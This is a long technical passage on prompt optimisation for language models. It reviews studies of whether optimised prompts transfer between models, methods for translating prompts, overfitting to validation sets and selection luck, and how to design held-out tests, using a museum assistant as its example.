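Models differ in the text they learn from and in their further training, so the same words may affect them differently. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of a few worked examples in the prompt. Some orders brought accuracy close to the best published results, while others left it near chance, and an order that was good for one model was not reliably good for another.

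*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) cites two figures from earlier work on prompt order. Rankings of the possible orders correlated at only 0.05 between models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and one order gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 but 51.6% on another. Reordering neither adds nor removes advice, so these results directly show that a prompt's arrangement can suit one model and not another. The models are very old, but *Order Matters* (2025) still reports difficulty in finding orders that work well in general.

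Vera Zúñiga ran his own experiment without a task. He gave small models two random tokens, had each model repeatedly add the most likely next token given only the last two, and counted how often it ended up repeating a single token forever. He then repeated this with the same nine-token piece of a table of contents in front of the text. The share of runs that got stuck rose to nearly 100% for two models and fell to nearly zero for the other four. There were no questions to answer and no output to parse, so neither mistakes nor format can explain the difference.

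He tried several simpler explanations, including the length of the added text, whether it was prose or markup, and whether the model had been instruction-trained. Each failed when he tested more models or texts. The only explanation left was the particular combination of text and model. The experiment shows that the same words can have opposite effects on different models, but its setup is very different from ordinary prompting. When he let the models read the last 16 tokens instead of the last two, four of the six never got stuck, even without the added text.

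Some evidence also suggests that wording matters less on a more capable model. Melcer and colleagues had a proposer rephrase prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without changing their meaning, and found no significant improvement over the initial prompt on any of three datasets. With 30 runs per condition, they had a good chance of detecting a large effect, but they didn't test the rephrased prompts on other models. A direct test would paraphrase a prompt that fails to transfer. If the paraphrases fail just as badly, the exact wording isn't the cause.

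### There was little gain to transfer

Part of a winning prompt's gain may be luck, which doesn't carry over to another model. If the gain holds on new questions with the source model but disappears on the target model, luck is not the cause.

The results from Faisal and colleagues show both situations. For predicting a program's output, a model's own prompt gained only 0.8 points on held-out questions, so there was almost nothing to transfer. For predicting the input, models' own prompts gained 3.5 points, but transferred prompts lost 0.7. This seems to be a real gain that failed to transfer, although only one of the four models had improved significantly. On the other two tasks, models' own prompts gained 6.0 and 3.6 points, and transferred prompts kept about three-quarters of the gain.

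The chess study has a clearer case. Flash Lite's gain from its own prompt is too large to be luck, yet the same prompt made most of the other models perform worse. Its failure on those models must have another cause.

### Do optimisers diagnose mistakes or just try variants?

If an optimiser correctly identifies the source model's mistakes, its prompt should help other models that make the same mistakes. If it mostly tries generic advice and keeps whatever scores well, transfer depends on whether that advice also helps the target model.

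Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in 19,803 edits from real searches, 2,095 by MIPROv2 and the rest by TextGrad and GEPA. They recorded what kind of text each edit added and how accuracy changed. A plain comparison would be misleading, because optimisers may add warnings mainly when a prompt is already failing. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each kind of edit was, given the earlier prompt, the model and the dataset, and gave more weight to cases that went against the estimate. For each kind of edit, they calculated

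association = Σ wᵢTᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢTᵢ − Σ wᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)

Here Yᵢ is the change in accuracy after edit i, Tᵢ is 1 if the edit added that kind of text and 0 if it didn't, and wᵢ is the weight. The result is the average change for edits that added the text minus the average change for edits that didn't.

Four associations survived a correction for the number of tests, all of them among the MIPROv2 edits:

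- On arithmetic, edits that added reminders such as "make sure to" went with changes in accuracy 10.3 points worse than other edits.
- On logic, requests to be brief or simple went with changes 8.3 points worse.
- On tasks that involve processing a sequence, redundant material went with changes 6.0 points worse.
- On the same sequence tasks, advice to monitor one's own reasoning went with changes 6.2 points better.

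These are correlations, as Gong and Wen stress. One edit often changes several things at once, and the weights can't correct for factors that Gong and Wen didn't measure. The arithmetic result comes largely from one dataset, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the sequence group contains one dataset or two. Because Gong and Wen compared tasks rather than pairs of source and target models, their results can't directly explain cross-model transfer. The pattern would fit an optimiser that gives the same advice everywhere, but an optimiser that tried to diagnose mistakes and often misdiagnosed them could produce similar records.

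Melcer and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, because they changed what the proposer received. They had already found that wrong reference answers did no significant harm. When they gave the proposer no examples and just asked it to improve the prompt, accuracy still rose on two of the three datasets. On a logic dataset called Web of Lies, they also varied the number of rewrites per round from one to five and kept the one that scored best on a validation set. More rewrites gave somewhat better final prompts. With only one rewrite per round, the validation step gave no significant benefit over accepting every rewrite. Much of the benefit on this dataset therefore seems to have come from more attempts.

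One of the most successful prompts on Web of Lies contained a false rule. The puzzles ask which characters are telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer is "unknown". Claude gave that answer too often. In one run, a judge wrongly concluded that a puzzle had a definite solution, and the proposer turned this into a rule that all such puzzles have one. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately and found that the one containing this rule clearly improved accuracy. The rule worked because it countered Claude's tendency to answer "unknown". A model without that tendency would have gained little from the rule and could have wrongly answered the puzzles whose answer really is "unknown", but Melcer and colleagues didn't test the prompt on such a model.

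Still, there is direct evidence that better information about mistakes can help, at least for small models on programming tasks. Faisal and colleagues repeated their procedure without showing the proposer the models' long reasoning, though it still received the answers and whether they were correct. The prompts written with the reasoning scored higher in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task, by 2.9 points on average over all 16, and five of the differences were significant. Faisal and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt only on the source models, so it is unknown whether a better diagnosis makes a prompt work better on other models or makes it more specific to one.

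## What can be done when the model changes?

People who have to switch models can retest the old prompt, run a new search, or translate the old prompt by having a language model rewrite it for the new model. Anyone who expects to switch can instead optimise the prompt for several models from the start, so that it depends less on any one of them.

| Response | Cost | Data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
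| Keep and retest | one test run | held-out set | one company tried five adapted prompts and none was clearly better |
| Optimise again | a search for every task | training, validation and held-out sets | usually beats reuse, but some searches end below the initial prompt |
| Translate | from one model call to a long calibration | held-out set, and calibration tasks for some methods | good results, reported by the methods' own developers |
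| Optimise for several models | every candidate runs on every model | the same as for one search | good transfer in one study, for reasons that are unclear |

### Keeping the old prompt or searching again

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-support service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team ran the existing prompt on eleven candidate models. Two couldn't reliably produce the XML format the service needs, and a third had the same problem until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt. Nova 2 Lite was one of the two replacements they chose. With the old prompt unchanged, its accuracy was about five points higher than Haiku's on both an internal test and the public question set HotpotQA.

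They then tried five adapted prompts on Nova 2 Lite. Two were handwritten, one came from Amazon's prompt-rewriting tool and two came from MIPROv2. None was clearly better than the old prompt on both tests. The MIPROv2 prompts gained 6.6 and 8.0 points on the internal test but seemed to score slightly lower on HotpotQA, even though MIPROv2 had used HotpotQA questions to search for them. They also made the model decline to answer at least three times as often on the internal test. The tests could still have missed a modest improvement, because the 90% interval for the better handwritten prompt on HotpotQA ran from −1.1 to +4.6 points.

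Running a new search on the new model usually works better than reusing the old prompts. In the programming study by Faisal and colleagues, models gained more from prompts optimised for them than from transferred ones. The size of the advantage depends on the new model. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports on prompts that make creative writing more varied and original. On three models, transferred prompts achieved 84–112% of the gains from the model's own prompts. On the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, prompts from two other models achieved only 64–67% of the gain in variety and 79–83% of the gain in novelty.

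If searching on the new model is too expensive, a smaller model may be able to replace it in the search. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, tested about a hundred candidate prompts on each mid-sized model and reused the best ones on larger models from the same families. *S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model only to choose among existing prompts. ChatGPT writes ten ways of asking for a fact, such as a person's birthplace. The small model is tested with each on 100 examples, and the best prompt is then used on the large model. The paper reports that the chosen prompts consistently match the best of the candidates. Across 41 kinds of fact, the other models compared had the same best prompt as GPT-3.5 between 61% and 88% of the time, against 10% for a random choice. But these prompts are short questions that differ mainly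 in wording, so the result doesn't show that a small model can find the long instructions that would help a large one most.

### How PromptBridge translates a prompt

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, try to learn how two models' best prompts differ, so that they can adapt a prompt for a new task without another search. The method has three steps:

1. **Find pairs of good prompts.** They took 54 programming tasks and searched for a good prompt for each one, first on the source model and then on the target, using 20 questions per task. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts after seeing the results. The search kept three separate populations of prompts and occasionally moved the best ones between them. Task performance made up 80% of a prompt's score. The other 20% rewarded code that parsed, defined the required function and avoided risky commands.
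2. **Describe the difference.** GPT-5 read the pairs and summarised how the target's prompts tended to differ from the source's. This summary is the "mapping", and it is ordinary text.
3. **Translate.** For an unseen task, GPT-5 received the old prompt and the summary and wrote a version for the target model. This step needs no examples from the new task.

The calibration takes a lot of computation because it runs 108 searches, one per task on each model. The settings allow up to 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 rewrites in each search, though the search skips questions the model has already solved. The museum has only one prompt to move, so it would do better to run one search. PromptBridge makes more sense for a company moving hundreds of prompts between the same two models.

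### How much PromptBridge gained

Wang and colleagues use "model drifting" to mean the change in performance when a prompt moves to another model. They measure it as the target model's score with the source model's best prompt minus the target's score with its own best prompt, so a shortfall appears as a negative number. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.70% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.47% with its own, a shortfall of 10.8 points. GPT-5's shortfall with Llama's best prompt was only 2.4 points.

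These shortfalls are probably overstated. The search for each model's own prompt used 50 questions, apparently from HumanEval itself, and the final scores seem to include them, since 79.47% matches 391 correct answers out of 3 × 164. Llama also scored 68.70% with the default prompt, so GPT-5's prompt neither helped nor harmed it.

The main test moved a GPT-4o prompt to three other models. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across five programming benchmarks.

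| Prompt | o3 | o4-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o prompt, unchanged | 63.5 | 65.1 | 37.2 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 without the mapping | 62.7 | 67.8 | 40.6 |
| MIPROv2, run on the calibration data | 60.2 | 66.7 | 39.7 |
| GEPA, run on the calibration data | 65.1 | 69.5 | 22.6 |
| PromptBridge | 69.0 | 70.7 | 42.6 |

PromptBridge beat direct reuse in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It also did about as well as running its own search method directly on the target model, which averaged 69.8% on o3 and 68.0% on o4-mini. However, the reused "GPT-4o prompt" has the same scores as the prompt the paper elsewhere calls a default. The gains over direct reuse are therefore gains over something close to an initial prompt, not over a prompt optimised for GPT-4o.

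SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, provides a better test because the old prompt had actually been optimised, on o4-mini. o3 solved 32.0% of the tasks with the default prompt, 33.4% with the old prompt and 46.0% with the translated prompt. The paper's headline relative gain of 27.39% comes from dividing the 12.6-point improvement by 46.0, but its own formula divides by 33.4, which gives 37.7%. On Llama 3.1 70B, translation raised the score from 7.6% to 8.8%, or six more tasks.

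The mapping's contribution is less clear. On HumanEval and a second benchmark, xCodeEval, Llama averaged 45.0% with the unchanged prompt, 52.2% with PromptBridge, and 51.1% when GPT-5 rewrote the prompt knowing only the names of the target model and the benchmark. When Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-5 in both the second and third steps, the average fell to 36.9%, lower than with the unchanged prompt. The mapping seems to help more on o3, but most of that advantage comes from CodeContests, and the calibration tasks included training problems from the same collection. In a system of four cooperating agents, PromptBridge beat direct reuse in four comparisons and lost in the other four.

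### Amazon's translation procedure

Venkataraman and colleagues adapt only a prompt's output rules and formatting to the new model. One language-model agent extracts the model's requirements from the provider's specification, and another turns them into guidance. The program then tries different combinations of rules and formatting. It rejects any prompt that produces invalid JSON, unparseable output or a policy violation, and scores the others by

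utility = F1 − λ × risk

The risk term penalises format violations, policy violations and answers that change between repeated runs, and λ sets its weight. If, on the validation set, the winning prompt fails the format and policy checks or scores too far below a baseline, the program goes back to the last prompt that worked. Each search allows 60 trials, each scored on only ten examples, and most searches settle within 8 to 13 trials.

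The translated prompts roughly matched those that experts wrote. On Nova Lite with text inputs, for example, they scored 76.50 F1 and the experts' prompts scored 76.61. Venkataraman and colleagues also report that manual iteration fell by 97%, from 60 person-days per model to two. They assessed their own workload and don't explain how they counted the days. The figures are exactly 60 and two for all five models in the comparison, which suggests they are rough estimates. The two days cover overseeing the process but not building it.

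Translation can also make every later call more expensive. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the text-only translated prompt raised the cost per product from 5.1 to 16.2 cents for a gain of 0.56 F1 points. Over a million products, that would add about $111,000.

### Optimising for several models from the start

If a single model scores every candidate, the search may favour prompts that suit that model's quirks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treat this as a cause of poor transfer and use three models to score candidates instead (*Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, 2026). They also mention a 2023 method that mixed models during the search and produced prompts that worked better across models.

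The method of Zhao and colleagues first estimates which parts of the prompt matter. It uses the loss L, which is lower when a model considers the reference answer more likely. For each short segment j of the prompt, the program calculates

Iⱼ = Σₜ (∂L/∂eₜ) · (e_mask − eₜ)

Here eₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the model, and e_mask is the list for a blank token. The formula estimates how quickly the loss would start to rise if the program gradually blanked out the segment. These are actual gradients, unlike TextGrad's, so computing them requires access to a model's weights.

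Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrites the prompt, with instructions to preserve the important parts. Three open models, from the gpt-oss, Qwen and Gemma families, each measure the loss for every new version. Zhao and colleagues call them judges, though they don't grade any answers. Because their losses are on different scales, the program standardises them before averaging:

J(p) = (1/3) Σₘ (Lₘ(p) − μₘ) / σₘ

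For model m, μₘ and σₘ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss across the candidate prompts. The method selects the prompt with the lowest J.

Zhao and colleagues tested the finished prompts on two models that weren't used in the search, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, although the second is a smaller model from the same family as one of the three scoring models. The prompts averaged 86.3% accuracy on mathematics and reasoning tasks with GPT-4.1 nano and 74.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. TextGrad's prompts scored 83.6% and 65.9%, and a standard handwritten prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning scored 81.7% and 71.3%. The new prompts transferred well, but it isn't clear that using three scoring models was the reason. Going back to a single scoring model lowered the score on Qwen2.5-14B by only 0.6 points, and Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison on the two new models, where it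 would have tested their explanation.

### Comparing three prompts on the new model

None of these methods is reliable enough to use without a test. The museum should score the initial prompt, the old prompt and a re-optimised prompt on the new model, using the same questions for all three. Neither the old search nor the new one should have used those questions.

The museum should also decide in advance how much higher a prompt must score to justify switching to it. The right threshold depends on the number of questions. Suppose the museum chooses four points. It starts with the initial prompt and switches to the old optimised prompt only if that scores at least four points higher. It then switches to the re-optimised prompt only if that scores at least four points higher than the prompt it kept. The figures below are invented.

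| Case | Initial prompt | Old prompt | Re-optimised prompt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 64% | 72% | re-optimised |
| B | 61% | 70% | 71% | old |
| C | 74% | 69% | 73% | initial |

In case A, the old prompt gives the new model only a small part of the available gain. In case B, the new search adds almost nothing. If 70% was already good enough, the museum could have tested the first two prompts and skipped the search.

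In case C, the new model may already return clean JSON and handle dates correctly, so the old prompt's extra instructions only lower its score. If the museum had left the initial prompt out of the comparison, it would have seen a rise from 69% to 73% and credited the new search with four points. But it could have scored slightly higher than 73% by deleting the old instructions.

The initial prompt sometimes scores higher than the optimised one. An optimised prompt that Shi and colleagues moved to GPT-4.1 scored below the initial prompt on one of their five reasoning tasks. When Wang and colleagues ran MIPROv2 directly on o4-mini, using questions from the test benchmarks, the average score fell from 65.1% with the default prompt to 52.9%. The whole fall came from one benchmark, where the score dropped from 79% to 16%, and the average on the other four rose slightly.

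## Does the gain survive on examples the optimiser never saw?

Even if the museum never changes its model, the optimised prompt will probably do worse on visitors' questions than its validation score suggests. Two common reasons are that the proposer model can copy training answers into the prompt and that the winning validation score is usually partly due to luck.

Memorised answers and lucky scores need different remedies. A line such as "The museum bought the harbour scene in 1923" helps with only one question, and anyone who reads the prompt can find it and delete it. But reading a prompt can't show whether it won by luck. Even a prompt full of sensible general advice may have done so, and the only way to find out is to try it on more questions.

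### A research agent and 500 new tasks

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in one experiment, reported in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to optimise the two prompts of an agent that writes cited reports from a fixed collection of news articles. One prompt is for an orchestrator that plans the work and writes the report, and the other is for a researcher that searches the articles. GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts.

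Each report received a score between 0 and 1:

score = gate × weighted average of four citation scores

The gate is 1 if the report answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so a wrong answer makes the whole score 0. The citation scores cover whether each link exists in the collection, whether the cited page is relevant and supports the specific claim, and whether the citations are numbered properly. Language models judged relevance and support. The proposer received written feedback on each part of the score. In a separate comparison, the held-out gain disappeared when the proposer received only a single number.

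Lumer and colleagues grouped the tasks by source article and assigned whole groups to the training, validation or held-out set, so no topic appeared in more than one set. The training and validation sets each had 24 tasks on 12 topics, and the held-out set had 500 tasks on 254 topics. A random split could have put two questions about the same article in different sets, and a fact copied from one might have helped with the other.

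The search ran the agent 240 times and produced six new versions of the prompts. The fourth had the highest validation score.

| Examples | Initial prompts | Optimised prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (24 tasks) | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| Held-out (500 tasks) | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The held-out gain is too large to be chance, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107, but reporting only the validation gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6. Scores rose on 287 held-out tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. The largest falls happened because the new prompts require the agent to put its answer first, so it sometimes commits to a wrong answer where it used to hedge.

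They then repeated the search twice with the same settings and different random seeds, which change the random choices made along the way.

| Search | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The held-out gain was clearly positive in all three searches and averaged 0.107. The validation gain was larger each time, by about 0.03 to 0.16. The third search had the smallest validation gain but still beat the first on held-out tasks, so validation scores weren't reliable even for ranking the searches.

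### Half the prompt was an answer key

The winning prompts from the first search totalled about 3,600 words, up from about 1,070 at the start. Nearly half of that was an answer key. The proposer had listed training questions word for word, with their answers and the addresses of the source pages, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". The key took up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's.

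The key is an unlikely cause of the inflated validation score. The validation tasks had no topics in common with the training tasks, so a list of training answers could hardly have answered them. Validation scores did tend to be higher when the key made up more of the prompt, with a correlation of 0.83 across the initial prompts and the six new versions. But the edits that extended the key also added useful rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it.

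Lumer and colleagues also tested the key on the 24 training questions, where it had the best chance of helping. The optimised prompts raised the score there by 0.090, about as much as on unrelated topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. They then wrote 96 new questions about the training articles. The gain was 0.071 for articles whose answers appeared in the key and 0.154 for the others. Some entries in the key didn't match the reference answers.

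They conclude that the key produced no gain. The results show no sign of a benefit, but they don't rule one out. The agent already answered 22 of the 24 training questions correctly, so the key could have corrected at most two answers, though its source addresses might also have improved the citations. The agent attempted each question only once with each prompt. If scores vary as much here as on the 500 held-out tasks, the 95% range for the gain is about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes both zero and the full validation gain of 0.202. The difference between 0.071 and 0.154 could also easily be chance, because each side had only 48 questions.

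Leaked test questions can raise a score in other settings. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, deliberately included test questions in the feedback to the proposer. Test accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those questions.

Lumer and colleagues then tested how much of the gain came from the general rules. They deleted the key from the winning prompts, along with two citation examples that contained answers, and ran what was left on 100 held-out tasks. The initial prompts scored 0.684, the shortened ones 0.731 and the full ones 0.767. They call the shortened version a hand-written recipe and argue that a person who wrote down the same rules would get most of the improvement. But the shortened version is GEPA's output with parts removed, and a person starting from nothing might not have thought of those rules.

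The test was also too small to show how much the rules and the deleted text each contributed to the gain. The shortened prompts gained 0.047 over the initial ones, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.106. Restoring the deleted text added another 0.036, with an interval that also includes zero. The rules may account for nearly all of the gain, or the deleted text may have helped too, for example by showing the agent how to match a question to a source.

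### How lucky is the best of six?

If the key didn't cause the gap between 0.202 and 0.079, selection may have done. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate. For each held-out task, take the score with the optimised prompts and subtract the score with the initial ones. Lumer and colleagues report that these differences average 0.079, and that the average is 0.247 times their standard deviation. The standard deviation is therefore 0.079 / 0.247, or about 0.32. On 24 tasks, this gives

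standard error = 0.32 / √24 ≈ 0.065

A new prompt that is no better than the initial one will therefore often look 0.065 better or worse. Now suppose the search produces six equally good prompts, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The largest of six such errors is, on average, 1.27 standard errors above zero:

expected luck = 1.27 × 0.065 ≈ 0.08

Luck of this size would explain about two-thirds of the 0.123 gap. The effect of luck also varies by about 0.04 from one search to the next, so a gap of 0.123 wouldn't be surprising.

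The independence assumption is clearly wrong here, because each version kept much of the previous version's text and all six were compared with the same initial scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expected luck would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it to about 0.06. It would also shrink if one prompt were clearly better than the rest, because that prompt could win without luck. So 0.08 is a rough estimate, and probably too high.

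Three tasks account for more than half of the validation gain. When Lumer and colleagues scored the validation tasks again, the number of correct answers had risen from 21 of 24 (87.5%) to all 24. A wrong answer scores 0, so moving three tasks from 0 to about 0.87 adds about 0.11 to the average. On held-out tasks, the share of correct answers rose by only three percentage points.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a general formula for the best of k prompts on n examples:

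expected luck ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the differences. The formula makes the same independence assumption and overestimates the luck when k is small. For Lumer and colleagues' six prompts, it gives 0.12, while the exact average for six independent errors is 0.08. It is still useful for planning. Using four times as many validation examples halves the luck. Trying 20 prompts instead of six increases it by about half, according to the exact averages.

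### Comparing the gain with the luck

Giummarra and colleagues also used simulation to estimate how large a gain luck alone could produce. They took the actual score differences between a winning prompt and its starting point, shifted them to average zero, and flipped their signs at random to imitate a prompt with no real advantage. They did this once for each prompt in the search, kept the best result, and repeated the whole process 20,000 times.

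They ran two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on competition mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. SkillOpt edits a "skill", a document of advice placed before the model's prompt, and accepts an edit only if the score on a validation set rises. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash in points out of 100. "Typical luck" is the median gain in the simulation.

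| Search | Validation examples | Candidates | Validation gain | Typical luck | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, mathematics | 100 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 50 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |

The two searches on mathematics had the same validation gain, but only GEPA's was larger than luck would typically produce, and only GEPA's held on examples the optimiser never saw. Four searches are too few to establish a cut-off, and Giummarra and colleagues warn against using the calculation as a rule for accepting prompts. The calculation also ignores similarities between successive prompts.

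A gain that came from luck should shrink towards zero on new examples, so SkillOpt's loss of 6.2 points on HotpotQA needs another explanation. SkillOpt accepted only one edit, an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers. This made the answers longer, and HotpotQA's F1 score penalises words that aren't in the reference answer.

With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, the same optimiser raised the score on the HotpotQA validation questions from 62.0 to 77.6. On 500 held-out questions, however, the final skill scored 3.2 points below the baseline, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to −1.4. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 15.6-point validation gain. If Qwen's scores varied as much as DeepSeek's, the best of 20 edits with no real effect would gain more than about 9 points only one time in twenty.

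The two comparisons also have different baselines. The 15.6-point gain is relative to a one-line starting skill, but the 3.2-point loss is relative to a prompt with no skill, which scored 82.2 on the held-out questions. The starting skill, or the software that tested it, may have lowered Qwen's score so much that the edit recovered most of the loss but not all of it. Even a real validation gain can be useless if the search starts from something worse than the prompt already in use. Running the starting skill on the held-out questions would show whether that was the case here.

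### Small sets hide large differences

Mitra and Mahmud compared validation and test gains across a wider range of tasks in law, general knowledge, mathematics, privacy and following instructions. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. In the 17 of their 19 searches that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 points on the test set, so about two-thirds of the gain survived. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of the searches. Test accuracy rose in nine of those 12 and fell by one question in each of the other three.

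Selection luck is only one possible cause of the shrinkage. From the second round on, the proposer also received the validation questions as feedback, so it could tailor the prompt to them. It was told not to reuse any question it saw, so outright copying probably played a small part.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average gain fell only from 2.9 points on validation questions to 2.6 on test questions. On the other tasks, it fell from 15.0 to 8.9. Six of the ten MMLU searches kept the last prompt instead of the best-scoring one, which removes most of the luck involved in picking the top score. That may partly explain the smaller drop, but MMLU also differs from the other tasks in many ways.

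An average can also hide how much a prompt changes individual results. On a set of 49 legal questions about hearsay, GPT-4o mini answered one fewer correctly after optimisation, but eight answers had gone from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Some answers change even between two runs of the same prompt.

Two sets of prompts can score the same on a small validation set but differ on new questions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) optimised the prompts of three GPT-5.5 agents that debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. On a 24-question development set, two of the optimised versions tied with 16 right answers each, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out questions, one got 71 right and the other 61, a difference of more than eight percentage points. The original prompts got 64 right, three more than the weaker optimised version.

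The stronger version got every question right that the weaker one did, plus ten more. On 24 randomly chosen questions, the two would still tie about one time in eight. On average, they would differ by only two questions, which is easy to mistake for noise.

Ji compared seven optimised versions on the held-out set, and picking the best of seven favours a lucky score. The best version beat the original prompts by 5.8 points. A difference that large would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time in a single comparison, but about 11% of the time after correcting for seven. Rerunning the original prompts changed their score by about 3.3 points. On a second set of 120 questions, the chosen version gained 5.0 points. This is better evidence because Ji chose the version before testing it on those questions.

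### New questions of a different kind

The held-out sets described so far mostly contain questions like the training ones. The museum's future questions may be different, for example if it tunes its prompt on paintings and later opens a gallery of photographs.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study this under the name "prompt distributional overfitting". For a prompt p, they define the gap

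Δ(p) = L_new(p) − L_train(p)

where L is the average loss, such as the error rate, on the new kind of question or on the training questions. A prompt overfits in this sense if optimisation lowers the training loss and widens the gap. A held-out set with the same kind of questions as the training set can't detect this.

The definition also covers some prompts that do no harm. Suppose a prompt cuts the error rate from 40% to 20% on paintings and from 60% to 55% on photographs. The prompt helps with both, but it counts as overfitted because the gap between them grows from 20 to 35 points. For the museum, it matters more whether the optimised prompt does worse on photographs than the initial prompt did.

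Fu and colleagues think optimised prompts drift because they grow longer and fill up with narrow rules. They express this as

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

A rule's scope is a number from 0 to 1 for how widely the rule applies. In a counting task, "list each item before adding up" has wide scope, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" has narrow scope. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so the optimiser TextReg uses a language model to estimate it. TextReg discards criticism that concerns only particular examples. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has become longer or its rules narrower, and if so requests a shorter or more general version.

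Prompts optimised on logic puzzles with three objects were tested on puzzles with five and seven. Prompts optimised on one set of arithmetic problems were tested on two others. Each result is an average over four separate searches. Prompts optimised by TextGrad scored lower than an unoptimised prompt for step-by-step reasoning in 14 of 24 combinations of test set and model, while those optimised by TextReg scored lower in only two. On five-object deduction puzzles with the small model Phi-3.5-mini, TextGrad's prompts scored 46.1%, the unoptimised prompt 57.0% and TextReg's 57.9%.

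This is good evidence that an optimised prompt can do worse than a simple one on related tasks, but weaker evidence about the cause. Fu and colleagues tuned all the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on four other models, so both the questions and the model changed. Some of the losses may be failures of cross-model transfer, like those in the chess study. Testing the same prompts on the harder puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B would separate the two effects. The optimised prompts didn't always do worse. On seven-object tracking puzzles with Llama 3.1 8B, TextGrad's prompts scored 66.7% and the unoptimised prompt 48.5%.

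### What a mathematical bound can promise

Statistical theory can limit how much worse a prompt will do on new examples than on the ones used to tune it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds. For a single chosen prompt p, a simple version is

true error ≤ measured error + √( [ln(1/P(p)) + ln(m/δ)] / 2m )

Here m is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. P(p) is the probability that a language model would write the prompt p after some introductory text. If that text is fixed before anyone looks at the examples, the bound holds for every possible prompt at once, however many the optimiser tries. But the bound includes a larger allowance for less probable prompts, so the allowance is small for a short, natural question and huge for a long list of special rules.

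Madras and colleagues tried a related bound on a hate-speech task, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and between 150 and 300 examples. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the tightest bound, an error rate of at most 46.8% on new examples, with 90% confidence. Its measured error on test examples was 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimised only for accuracy, had a bound of 163%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Yet its test error was only 14.1%, so a useless bound doesn't mean a prompt is bad.

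A fresh test set gives a much tighter limit. With 150 new examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the 90% limit about 9 points above the measured error, whatever the prompt's length, so a measured error of 11.2% would have a limit of about 20%. Madras and colleagues accept that their best bound is too high to be useful in itself, but see more promise in using it to steer the search towards natural prompts. The two prompts they optimised that way with some introductory text had the lowest test errors, though the differences could be chance.

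Both kinds of limit apply only if the examples are independent draws from the same population as future inputs, and the model and scoring rule stay the same. If the examples were all paintings, for instance, neither limit would apply to photographs.

### Designing a held-out test

The museum should split its questions by catalogue entry, so that every question about a painting goes into the same set. If it expects to add new galleries, it should also keep every question about one room out of the search. Anyone working with documents can similarly split by article, author or source.

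The proposer should learn as little as possible about the validation questions. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give their optimiser only the overall validation accuracy, with no information about individual questions. A language model then reviews the whole history of the search and picks or writes the final prompt, which need not be the one with the top validation score. They report that its choice sometimes did better on the test set than the top-scoring prompt.

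The museum should choose one optimised prompt before it opens the held-out set, then run that prompt and the initial one on the set once each. If it uses the set to choose among several prompts, it needs new questions to estimate the gain without bias. Giummarra and colleagues point to statistical methods that allow limited reuse of a held-out set, but collecting more questions is simpler.

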